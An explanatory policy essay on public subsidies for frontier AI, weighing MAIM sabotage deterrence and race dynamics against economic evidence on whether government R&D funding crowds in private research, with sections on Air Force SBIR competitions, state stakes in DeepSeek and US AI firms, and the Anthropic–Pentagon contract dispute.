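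### Why a national project might invite sabotage

A state that fears losing an AI race can sabotage a rival's project as well as spend more on its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect such sabotage. Schmidt had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called for much more public spending on AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government can fund a great deal of research without seeking dominance. But a national race to AGI of the kind proposed to Congress in 2024 looks much more like a bid for dominance.

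Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could use tireless AI scientists to develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and perhaps find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Russia and China, they reason, would not rely on an American promise never to do this, so each would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

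*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains why sabotaging an AI project could work. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Protecting a project against sabotage would take time and money away from research. A subsidised project that moved underground might therefore lose much of the speed the government had paid for.

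In an early response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned that poor intelligence could lead a country to attack too early. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a country would lose its project whether it stopped or carried on and was attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that carrying on is worse than stopping, because the government would also have to pay to protect its project and risk further escalation.

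In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepts that states will act to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but doubts that sabotage would do more than delay it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and their computers are spread over many sites. MIRI therefore wants countries to set the threshold for intervening much earlier, at advanced chipmaking or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

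Hendrycks and Khoja propose a later trigger, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect the move from there to superintelligence to take months or years, long enough for a rival to act. MIRI replies that it might be much quicker, and that laboratories can approach the trigger gradually, through steps that each seem too small to justify a war. The second objection has grown stronger as laboratories have handed more of their research to AI, with no obvious point at which AI stops assisting researchers and starts working autonomously.

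MAIM also requires rivals to know about each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this would be harder than supporters of MAIM admit. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information makes teams more reckless, but teams in that model can only race, whereas governments under MAIM can use what they learn to stop each other. If governments could see a rival's progress but not stop it, transparency might make them more reckless too.

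*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a review of the debate, puts rough odds on the argument. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then do serious damage to American AI development, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks delay AI by at least six months. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and Delaney notes that they depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Even so, a one-in-four chance of such a confrontation would count heavily against a national project.

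The argument that subsidies could provoke an attack applies only to money that visibly serves a bid for sole control of superintelligence. A $1 million grant for materials research or a tax deduction for servers would hardly provoke one. The argument would apply just as much to a private company that made such a bid without a subsidy.

### The danger of holding back alone

The obvious objection is that a country that stops subsidising AI may fall behind. In the trade example, A gets $625 million if it holds back while B subsidises, but $725 million in a race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. If so, a country that gave up even a small lead might never recover it. In the Armstrong model, a leader that slows down alone also narrows the gap, which leaves everyone with less room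 for safety.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the choice can look like a prisoner's dilemma but denies that racing serves a country's own interest, partly because racing makes its rival more likely to race too. The trade example shows how strong that effect would have to be. Suppose B will certainly subsidise if A does, but might hold back if A holds back. A then does better on average by holding back if the chance that B will also hold back is above about 36%. If B will subsidise regardless, as many in Washington believe China will, A only loses money by holding back. A's best choice therefore depends on how rivals actually behave, which is an assumption in the models.

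The value of a lead is also in dispute. An essay in *Lawfare* argues that weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread faster still because software is easy to copy. On that view, no country can win the competition permanently. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that a country could reach advanced AI after its rivals and still pull ahead later if it coped better with accidents, misuse and disruption. These are good reasons not to panic over a lead of a few months, but they carry less weight if AI research speeds up so sharply that those months decide the outcome, as Amodei and Hendrycks fear.

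Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends preparing for either possibility. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Such spending may alarm rivals less, because it protects a country without threatening anyone else's survival.

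Private funding weakens both sides of this argument in the American case. If the government cancelled its AI research grants, the big technology companies would keep spending, so the United States would lose little of its lead and China would have little reason to be reassured. A rival would notice restraint only if it also covered private laboratories.

### Paying for safety or for joint research

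Some critics of the race would keep the public money but redirect it. Delaney recommends research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on ways for countries to verify each other's promises. Both are useful whether or not sabotage would deter a race. Hendrycks and Khoja list technical verification methods such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. A company has little reason to develop tools for proving to a foreign government that it is keeping an agreement, so this work fits the economic case for subsidies unusually well.

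In the Armstrong model, safety research could lower the chance of disaster without either country having to give up its place in the race. In the original version, a team loses one unit of speed for each unit of safety. If research halved that loss for every team, then by the same reasoning the leader could double its precautions. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance of disaster would fall from 62.5% to 25%, a larger drop than when a subsidy adds 0.2 to the leader's capability. However, safety research can also have military uses. An army would be quicker to adopt a model that reliably follows orders, so a rival might see the research as a threat.

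Armstrong and colleagues go further and recommend joint research, in which teams merge and share discoveries. This would reduce both enmity and the number of competitors. If enmity between the two teams in the example halved to 0.4, the chance of disaster would again fall to 25%. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that collaboration was the rational American response after a Chinese company matched a recent OpenAI model. Some people call a joint project like this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together.

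AI is less suited to a shared laboratory than particle physics because its results have immediate military and commercial value. Each government could take what it learned from the joint project and continue the work secretly at home. The leading country would also give away more than it received, at least at first. A narrower project on medicine or methods for testing dangerous models would be easier to agree on, but it would not affect most of the military competition.

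## Does public money add to private research?

The best-known evidence that public money increases private research comes from defence budgets. Moretti and colleagues (2025) compared industries across OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, and separately examined French firms. When government funding for research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research there rose by 5% to 6%.

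Moretti and colleagues used only the changes in public funding that they could predict from defence budgets, to avoid crediting public money with growth that was already under way. Suppose aerospace normally gets 40% of a country's defence research money and drug companies get 1%. If a new threat leads the government to add $1 billion, aerospace can expect another $400 million and drug companies $10 million, regardless of recent discoveries in either industry. If private research then grows faster in aerospace, the public money is a likely reason.

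But a government that funds more defence research usually buys more weapons as well. Aerospace firms may do extra research because they expect aircraft orders, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect of the research funding. The result also depends most on the industries that gain most from rising defence budgets, which did not include AI laboratories in the years the study covers.

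Moretti and colleagues also found that the extra private research made industries more productive, and that public funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. The study covered OECD countries, which are mostly American allies and don't include China, so it doesn't measure how much American funding helps Chinese firms.

### Applying the estimate to AI

Take the $3.3 billion federal budget for non-defence AI research and the $109 billion of private investment in American AI. A 10% rise in the public figure would be $0.33 billion. If private spending responded as it did in the OECD study, it would grow by between

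5% × $109 billion ≈ $5.5 billion and 6% × $109 billion ≈ $6.5 billion

Each public dollar would then bring in 17 to 20 private ones. But in the French data, each extra public euro brought in about €0.85 of company research (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*).

The gap arises because the return on each public dollar equals the percentage effect multiplied by the ratio of private to public spending, which is 33 in the AI figures. At that ratio, a 10% rise in public funding would have to raise private spending by only about 0.26% to return 85 cents on the dollar. The OECD study does not show that a 5% to 6% response still holds when public money is such a small part of the total.

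For 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut funding for non-defence AI research by about a third. By the OECD rule, this would lower private investment by roughly a fifth, or over $50 billion at the 2025 level. The largest share of the federal money goes to medical research, and it is hard to believe that investors would pull $50 billion out of companies like OpenAI because the government was funding fewer studies of medical AI.

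Counting only private research spending would reduce the multiple. If a tenth of the $109 billion paid for research, the predicted gain would shrink to between $0.5 billion and $0.7 billion, which would still be about twice the French return.

### American research budgets since 1947

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) found a much smaller private response to most American research funding. They identified 257 large changes in the budgets of five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019, and read budget documents, presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why each one happened. They left out 46 changes that they classed as reactions to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages. The other 211 had causes like the Soviet launch of Sputnik or President Nixon's "war on cancer", which had little to do with whether American companies were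 about to become more inventive.

They then followed the whole American economy for up to 15 years after such changes, treating defence and non-defence research separately. They measured research as capital, meaning the accumulated value of past work less depreciation.

For each extra dollar of federal non-defence research capital, private research capital rose by at most 20 cents. With defence research, it was up by 85 cents per extra dollar after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below what it would otherwise have been.

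Fieldhouse and Mertens do not establish why the defence effect reversed. Defence research budgets tended to rise quickly and then fall back, which may be one reason. The cuts affected companies, universities and government laboratories alike. A firm that hired engineers for a military build-up may have let them go when it ended.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that defence and non-defence research affect productivity differently. An increase in non-defence funding that raised total government research capital by 1% made American businesses about 0.2% more productive after 15 years. They put the return on non-defence research at 140% to 210%, counting benefits to the whole economy. For defence research they found some gains between the second and eighth years but no lasting ones. They suggest this may be because secrecy slows the spread of military discoveries, and because defence money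 pays for more product development and less basic science. The benefits of defence research might also take longer than 15 years to appear.

These results and those of Moretti and colleagues could both be right, although they look inconsistent. Moretti and colleagues compared private research with public funding from shortly before, so they may have caught the early rise in private spending and missed the later fall. They also compared industries. If defence money let aerospace companies hire 1,000 engineers away from carmakers, research would grow in aerospace and shrink in the car industry. An industry comparison would show this as crowding in, but Fieldhouse and Mertens would find no change because they add up research across the whole economy.

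Their approach has its own weakness, because they can observe only one American economy. Much of the evidence comes from a few very large swings, especially NASA's growth during the space race. When they left NASA out, the productivity gain from non-defence research was about the same size but much less certain. The effect of defence research is also hard to isolate, because after an increase in it, the stock of military equipment grew by up to $1.88 for each dollar of research capital, and non-defence research grew as well. The 85 cents may therefore partly reflect a general build-up.

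The non-defence result shows that public research can be worth paying for even if companies barely respond, since a dollar that attracts only 20 cents of private money can still return 140%. But Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the return to the economy, not military strength, and defence research that did nothing for productivity may still have produced better missiles.

### Research in the hope of a later contract

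In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX alone to continue developing a lander for its return to the Moon. Three months later Blue Origin, a losing bidder, offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs if NASA let it back into the competition. Blue Origin would have been paying to do government research, but the winner could expect billions of dollars in later orders.

Belenzon and Cioaca think this kind of calculation explains much of the private money that follows public research contracts. They matched $5.9 trillion in federal contracts to a sample of 4,520 listed American firms between 1980 and 2015. To separate the effect of a contract from the qualities of the firm that won it, they predicted each firm's research contracts from those that went to the rest of its industry, much as Moretti and colleagues had done. An extra $10 million in research contracts led a firm to spend $4.7 million more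 of its own money on research. Its scientists published 3% more papers, and the number of renowned scientists it employed rose by 10%, but it didn't obtain more patents.

Research contracts don't include a written promise of future orders, so Belenzon and Cioaca looked for indirect signs of one. Among firms that won a research contract, 84% later received at least one production contract without competition, compared with 35% of firms that never won a research contract. The effect on scientific papers was strong for research contracts from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which awarded at least half of their contract money as production contracts without competition. There was no effect for contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, which awarded only 0.2% of its contract money that way. The effect was also stronger for science that rivals used in their patents but the firm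 did not use in its own. A company has little commercial reason to pay for such science, so the hope of a government order matters more.

Some of the $4.7 million may ultimately come from taxpayers, because federal rules let contractors recover part of the cost of their own research by adding it to the overheads they charge on government contracts. The firm still takes the risk at first.

Public money's effect on private research has weakened over time. Since the 1980s Congress has pushed agencies to hold more competitions, and a 1994 law directed them to buy commercial products where they could. Between 1980 and 2020, production contracts awarded without competition fell from 57% to 34% of all federal contract money, and research contracts fell from 13% to 8%. Firms that published no science received 6% of the sample's contract money in 1980 and 43% in 2015. A company that does excellent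 research for the government can now be less sure of winning the production contract that follows, so it has less reason to spend its own money on that research.

More competition may still have been worthwhile if it lowered prices. In a later version of the paper, Belenzon and Cioaca use a theoretical model to find that a government can get better quality at a lower total cost by tying the two contracts together if the research is far from a finished product and the firm can also make that product. The published version, *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D* (2025), uses data on $4.2 trillion of contracts and again finds that research contracts increase corporate science.

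A frontier AI laboratory can usually supply what it invents, so it meets one of the model's conditions. But unlike a typical defence contractor, it has a very large commercial market. OpenAI would try to build a better general model whether or not the Pentagon was likely to buy it, and a prototype contract worth at most $200 million is small compared with what such a laboratory already spends. The prospect of a later military order should matter more for work with few civilian customers, such as adapting a model to run on a submarine.

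The table shows what each study's results would imply for the same extra $330 million of public AI research. The middle column is calculated on the assumption that the percentage response carries over to AI, and the right-hand column on the assumption that the response per dollar does. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured accumulated research, so their row is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Study | Extra private spending, by percentage | Extra private spending, by dollar |
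|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues | $5.5–6.5 billion | $280 million (French firms) |
| Belenzon and Cioaca | $650 million | $155 million |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens, non-defence | Not applicable | Up to $66 million |

The right-hand column is easier to believe because it does not depend on private funding for AI being so much larger than public funding. But all three studies mostly describe other industries in earlier decades.

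### State venture funds and Chinese AI companies

Some evidence about AI companies themselves comes from China. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied investments by 1,863 Chinese government funds. The funds invested mostly through other funds, so the researchers traced ownership through up to four layers to find the companies that received the money. Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies.

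State funds chose companies that looked weaker. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced about three times as much software as the average state-backed one. By the end of 2023, the state-backed companies had increased their software output by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed ones. Beraja and colleagues see this as evidence against the view that corruption and poor judgement waste most of the money.

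However, high percentage growth is easier from a low base. If a state-backed company goes from 2 software products to 12 and a privately backed one goes from 6 to 30, the state-backed company has grown by 500%, compared with 400% for the other, but it has added only 10 products, compared with 24. In the real data, too, the privately backed companies produced more software in total. Companies that have had a bad year also tend to recover somewhat without help, which would make a fund that invests in weak companies look more effective than it is.

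Of the 4,115 AI companies that received both state and private money, about 71% received state money first. Private funds were more likely to follow when a state fund had bought shares in a company directly than when the state money had come through other funds. Direct purchases made the most difference for companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors see a direct purchase as a sign that officials favour the company, which is useful to know when so much depends on government policy.

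The 71% figure cannot show that state money caused the private investment. State funds may invest earlier in a company's life, or choose companies that private investors were already planning to back. The figure also leaves out the 5,508 state-backed AI companies, 57% of the total, that had received no private venture money by 2023. To measure how often state money attracted private investment, researchers would need to know how many of the 4,115 companies that received both would have found private investors anyway.

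The companies are also very different from a frontier laboratory. Beraja and colleagues identified about 1.4 million AI firms by searching business registrations for terms such as "big data" and "automation". A count of software products gives a door-entry system the same weight as a large language model. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief on the study, points out that it is also unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

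*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) gives stronger causal evidence, though for all industries together. In 2014 China changed its budget law to control local debt, which made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies. Cities that had relied heavily on subsidies had to change the most, and many turned to venture funds instead. Each extra percentage point in a city's subsidy rate before the reform led to 0.4% more government venture investment afterward. Private venture investment also rose more in the cities that had relied heavily on subsidies.

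Because Beijing imposed the reform on every city at once, the change is unlikely to reflect local officials' hopes for particular companies. But the reform both cut subsidies and encouraged state funds, so private investors may have come partly because a city had stopped subsidizing their companies' competitors. The study therefore compares one kind of public support with another, and doesn't show what would happen if a government with no venture funds created some. In the most affected cities, fewer new firms opened, but those that did had more capital, and patents increased.

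Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds generally preferred more mature companies with more registered capital. This seems to conflict with the other study, in which the AI companies were weak. The results may differ because the studies measured companies differently, since a company can have plenty of capital but little software. If government funds favour established companies, some of those companies could probably have raised the money elsewhere.

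More private investment in the affected cities is also consistent with the state's growing share of China's overall private-equity market. State money may be good at attracting private investors, but it can't attract those who have left the market.

### Police contracts that came with data

Governments can also supply AI companies with data. In an earlier study, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman examined Chinese facial-recognition companies that sold software to the police. Some police forces had many surveillance cameras and others had few, so similar contracts gave companies access to very different amounts of video. Companies that won contracts with forces with many cameras later produced substantially more commercial software than those that won contracts with forces with few.

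This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between winners and losers, because all the companies had won a police contract. Data seems the most likely explanation, since a company can use what it learns from police video to improve a product for shops or banks. But police forces with many cameras may differ in other ways that could also explain the result, such as being in richer cities with more commercial customers nearby. The researchers tried to allow for such differences but could not assign the contracts at random.

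A companion study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more facial-recognition software, and that the companies that supplied it then produced more software for both government and commercial buyers. The researchers detected no harm to AI companies without contracts. This is useful evidence against crowding out, because the unrest that prompted the purchases had little to do with how promising the companies were.

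Both studies concern procurement that acted partly as a subsidy, because the police paid companies for a product and also gave them data that helped them do further research. Facial recognition may be an unusually favourable case, because the state had far more of the right data than any company did. Developers trained early large language models mainly on text from the internet, which no police force controls. Western armed forces hold data that companies cannot easily get, such as drone video and maintenance records, and access to it could be worth more to a laboratory than a small grant. This data would probably help much more with military products than with a general-purpose chatbot.

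### When researchers, chips and power are scarce

When researchers are scarce, extra funding can raise their pay instead of the amount of research. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that this effect can be large because most research spending is pay. Using American wage data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects might be 30% to 50% too high. Firms that received no federal money also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research.

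Suppose AI laboratories employ 1,000 specialists at $500,000 each, a total of $500 million. The government then adds $100 million for hiring, and the laboratories keep their own spending unchanged. The result depends on how many more specialists are available. The middle row of the table assumes that a 1% rise in pay brings in about 0.5% more specialists.

| Supply of specialists | Average pay | Specialists employed |
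|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $600,000 | 1,000 |
| Grows slowly as pay rises | $565,000 | 1,063 |
| Unlimited at current pay | $500,000 | 1,200 |

Research spending has risen by 20% in every row, but the amount of research has risen by between 0% and 20%. That difference would not show up in a study that measures only spending.

The supply of researchers grows over a longer period. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the same increase in non-defence funding that raised productivity by 0.2% also raised the number of American researchers by up to 0.5% within three to eight years. The number of new doctorates in science and engineering was more than 1% higher after about ten years. A country can recruit researchers from abroad much faster than it can train them, though part of its gain is a loss to the countries they leave.

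Goolsbee found a similar problem with equipment. In *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998), he estimated that a 10% tax credit for buying equipment raised its price by 3.5% to 7%, so suppliers captured much of the benefit. AI chips may be an extreme case, because very few companies can make the best ones and a new factory takes years to build. The American deduction for equipment encourages every profitable company to buy servers sooner. If chipmakers are already selling all they can produce, the deduction may raise Nvidia's prices more than it increases the number of chips in American data centres.

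Late deliveries led Microsoft to cut its spending forecast, which suggests that supply is already tight. Data centres also need electricity, and new power stations and grid connections can take longer to build than the data centres. A subsidy for buying computing cannot remove these limits within a year or two. Subsidies for chip factories, power supply or workforce training could eventually do so, because they increase the supply of scarce inputs rather than demand for them.

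How much a subsidy raises prices also depends on its size. The extra $330 million in the earlier example is about what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend on data centres and equipment in three and a half hours, so it would hardly affect chip prices. It could still raise pay in a small field such as testing models for flaws that matter to nuclear security. A national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost $122 billion a year, about a sixth of those companies' 2026 capital spending. Buying that much when supply is short would probably raise prices for everyone. The government could avoid bidding up prices by using priority orders, but the project would still take chips that other buyers would have received.

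If the world's supply of leading chips is fixed for two years, a subsidy that moves some of them to American laboratories increases American research but not the world's total. A government that cares mainly about its position relative to a rival might accept that. But because American export controls already restrict what China can buy, most of the chips would come from other American companies or from allied countries, and China's laboratories would lose very little.

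## Can governments steer the research they pay for?

Public money can increase research without helping the armed forces, because companies may spend it on work of little military value. A funder can try to prevent this by specifying the technology it wants, buying shares in the company or attaching conditions to a contract. The best evidence on specifying technology comes from the US Air Force and suggests that funders may get more useful research when they specify less.

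### Open and specified competitions at the US Air Force

The Air Force pays small firms for applied research through a federal programme called Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR). It traditionally specified the technology it wanted, sometimes as narrowly as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

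Officials worried about the old approach because some firms won repeated SBIR awards without producing anything the armed forces used, and the big defence contractors seemed to be inventing less. In 1976 those contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar civilian firms, measured by their patents and how often later patents cited them. By 2019 they produced 15% to 40% fewer, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*.

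*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of each kind of award by comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity. Evaluators separately score a proposal's technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the highest-ranked proposals until the money runs out, which creates the cut-off the method requires.

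The comparison would be invalid if evaluators could push their favourites over the cut-off. That would have been difficult, because the three scores often disagreed. For 81% of applicants, at least one score conflicted with the outcome, as when a losing firm outscored a winner on its technology.

The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers tracked them until January 2023.

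| What happened to the firm later | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Won a defence contract outside SBIR | Up 11.4 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Raised venture capital | Up 12 points | No effect |
| Obtained a patent | Up 8.9 points | Possibly negative |
| Obtained a highly original patent | Up 7 points | No effect |
| Won more SBIR awards | No effect | Positive, but the evidence is weak |

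About one firm in six in the sample later won a defence contract outside SBIR, so a rise of 11.4 points is large, though the margin of error is wide. A first-stage open award paid only about $50,000, a third as much as a specified one, so the Air Force spent about $440,000 on open awards for each additional firm that won a defence contract, not counting the larger second-stage awards, which could reach $2 million.

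Specified awards mainly led to more awards of the same kind. Firms may have learned from them how to write good applications, or the awards may have rewarded firms that were content to rely on small research contracts.

### Why asking for less produced more

The open competitions may have succeeded because they attracted different firms, which were more likely to be in places like Silicon Valley and to have raised venture capital already. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked separately at 507 firms that had applied to a specified competition before an open one. Winning an open award still raised these firms' chances of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points.

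They also compared the specified topics with one another. They used software that measures how similar texts are to identify topics that had drawn varied proposals, a sign that the Air Force had left firms some freedom. Winning an award increased a firm's patenting more in these topics than in narrow ones, which suggests that the freedom to propose ideas matters in itself.

A likely reason is that Air Force officials didn't know what small technology firms were working on. An open competition let a firm adapt something it was already developing for civilian customers, and the award then helped it persuade investors that a very large customer was interested. Anduril, a defence technology company, received its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in defence contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril already had venture capital and might have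 done just as well without the award, so its success is much weaker evidence than the comparison of near-winners and near-losers.

The Air Force still steered research after it stopped naming technologies, because it chose the winners and asked firms to find a part of the Air Force that might buy the result. This worked better than describing the product in advance. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Pentagon with an SBIR programme to hold open competitions. The Genesis Mission, which sets out scientific challenges and invites teams to propose ways of meeting them, is somewhere between the two approaches.

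However, the study does not show that the Air Force got what it most needed. Howell and colleagues counted any later defence contract as a sign that the military had adopted a firm's technology, even if the contract was unrelated to the original award. Open awards brought useful firms into the defence market, but those firms did not necessarily solve a particular military problem. The government may have to say what it wants when a part has no civilian use, such as a component of a warhead. Some specified awards also succeeded. One firm received $149,000 in 2016 to work on gimbals, the pivoting mounts that keep a camera or sensor steady, and won a $7.5 million Air Force contract for them in 2018.

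The results may not apply to frontier laboratories. Half of the applicants had about five employees or fewer, and many were unknown to investors and to the Air Force. Both already know OpenAI, and $50,000 would not change its plans. But officials probably face the same lack of knowledge when they fund frontier laboratories. If they could not predict which small firms had useful ideas, they are unlikely to know better than a frontier laboratory which training method will work.

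### State investors in DeepSeek

Buying shares can give a government little control over research, even though it looks like a more direct way to steer it because shareholders normally vote on how a company is run. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is an example. It first took outside investment in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan. Some had speculated that China's national chip fund would lead the round. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, instead put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

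According to 金融界's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American publication The Information, the outside investors got a financial interest in DeepSeek but no votes. They could not sell their shares for five years and did not expect seats on the board. The only exception was China's national AI fund, which invested 1 billion yuan, received voting rights and could sell at any time.

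The national AI fund supplied only 2% of the money in the round, and at the reported valuation its stake would be about 0.25% of the company. Liang could easily outvote the fund unless its shares carry special rights, and none have been reported. The Chinese internet company Tencent reportedly planned to invest ten times as much and still got no vote, so the size of the fund's investment doesn't explain why the state got better terms. DeepSeek probably had other reasons to accommodate Beijing, whose goodwill matters to any large Chinese technology company.

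The better terms also make it doubtful that the investment was a subsidy. If the national AI fund paid the same price as Tencent for shares with more rights, it got a better deal than a private investor did. There is also no sign that the state's money changed DeepSeek's goals. Jiang's source said Liang had told investors that the company's only interest was making its models more intelligent.

The state's financial role grew in October, when DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion, more than twice what it raised in June. The investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported in November that company records list two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, as investors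 alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

These investors bought into a partnership set up for the round. The managing partner usually decides how such a partnership votes its shares, so the arrangement may have left Liang in control. DeepSeek had not published the voting terms by late November. The October round is good evidence that state-backed investors want a share of DeepSeek, but it gives little reason to think they can direct its research.

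### American proposals to own part of AI companies

In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering taking stakes in the leading American AI companies. Under the plan discussed with OpenAI, the company would give shares to the government, and a public fund would pass some of the profits to American households. That same week Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger government stake of 50%, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading company give the government 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

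These proposals do not appear to have led to anything so far. In August, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) still treated the fund as an open question.

A gift of shares to the government would be the reverse of a subsidy. It would also be a poor way to steer research, because other shareholders could outvote a government that held only 5%. The 50% that Sanders wanted could bring real control. The plan's stated purpose was to share profits, and it could even give the companies more influence over the government, because officials who want the public's shares to rise in value have a reason to avoid strict regulation. Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection from such regulation, as well as help against Chinese competitors.

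Washington already owns shares in many technology companies. By July 2026 it had announced 30 investments worth $26.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). In the best-known deal, the government used money left over from chip subsidies to buy 10% of the chipmaker Intel and became its largest shareholder. But it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so even the largest shareholder may have little say over a company's plans.

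Canada seems to have got more from written promises than it could have got from votes. Its deal with Cohere included commitments on jobs, computing and the location of the headquarters. Officials can check whether Cohere keeps these commitments, but none of them requires Cohere to pursue particular research.

### How the Pentagon's research agreements work

The Pentagon could pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each under its 2025 prototype awards. But when it signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million, about 1% of that maximum.

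OpenAI and Anthropic signed "other transaction" agreements with the Pentagon, which are exempt from most of the standard rules on U.S. government purchasing. This lets the two sides negotiate terms that an ordinary contract would fix in advance.

| Subject | Ordinary research contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Government usually sets detailed requirements at the start | Both sides can revise the goals as they learn |
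| Rights to software and data | Standard clauses, which depend largely on who paid for development | Both sides negotiate them |
| Payment | Often covers the company's costs, under federal accounting rules | Often a fixed sum for each completed stage |
| Later production | Usually requires a new competition | Can follow without one, if the first award was competitive and the prototype succeeded |

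The company may get a production contract without a new competition, which gives it a reason to build what the Pentagon wants. Belenzon and Cioaca believe the same incentive leads defence contractors to spend their own money on research. The Pentagon can also stop paying if the company misses a milestone, so it has some control without having to specify every detail.

The military lawyer Andrew Bowne surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023). He found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They preferred agreements they could negotiate quickly and change as the work went on, and Bowne recommends that the Pentagon make more use of flexible agreements called "other transactions". This is useful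 evidence about what attracts companies, but the Pentagon might attract more of them by asking for less. Flexible terms also allow a company to negotiate limits on how the armed forces use its product, as Anthropic did.

### The dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude

Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still barred the government from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. The Pentagon did not want suppliers to restrict military AI beyond what the law required.

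*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion, describes what happened next. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

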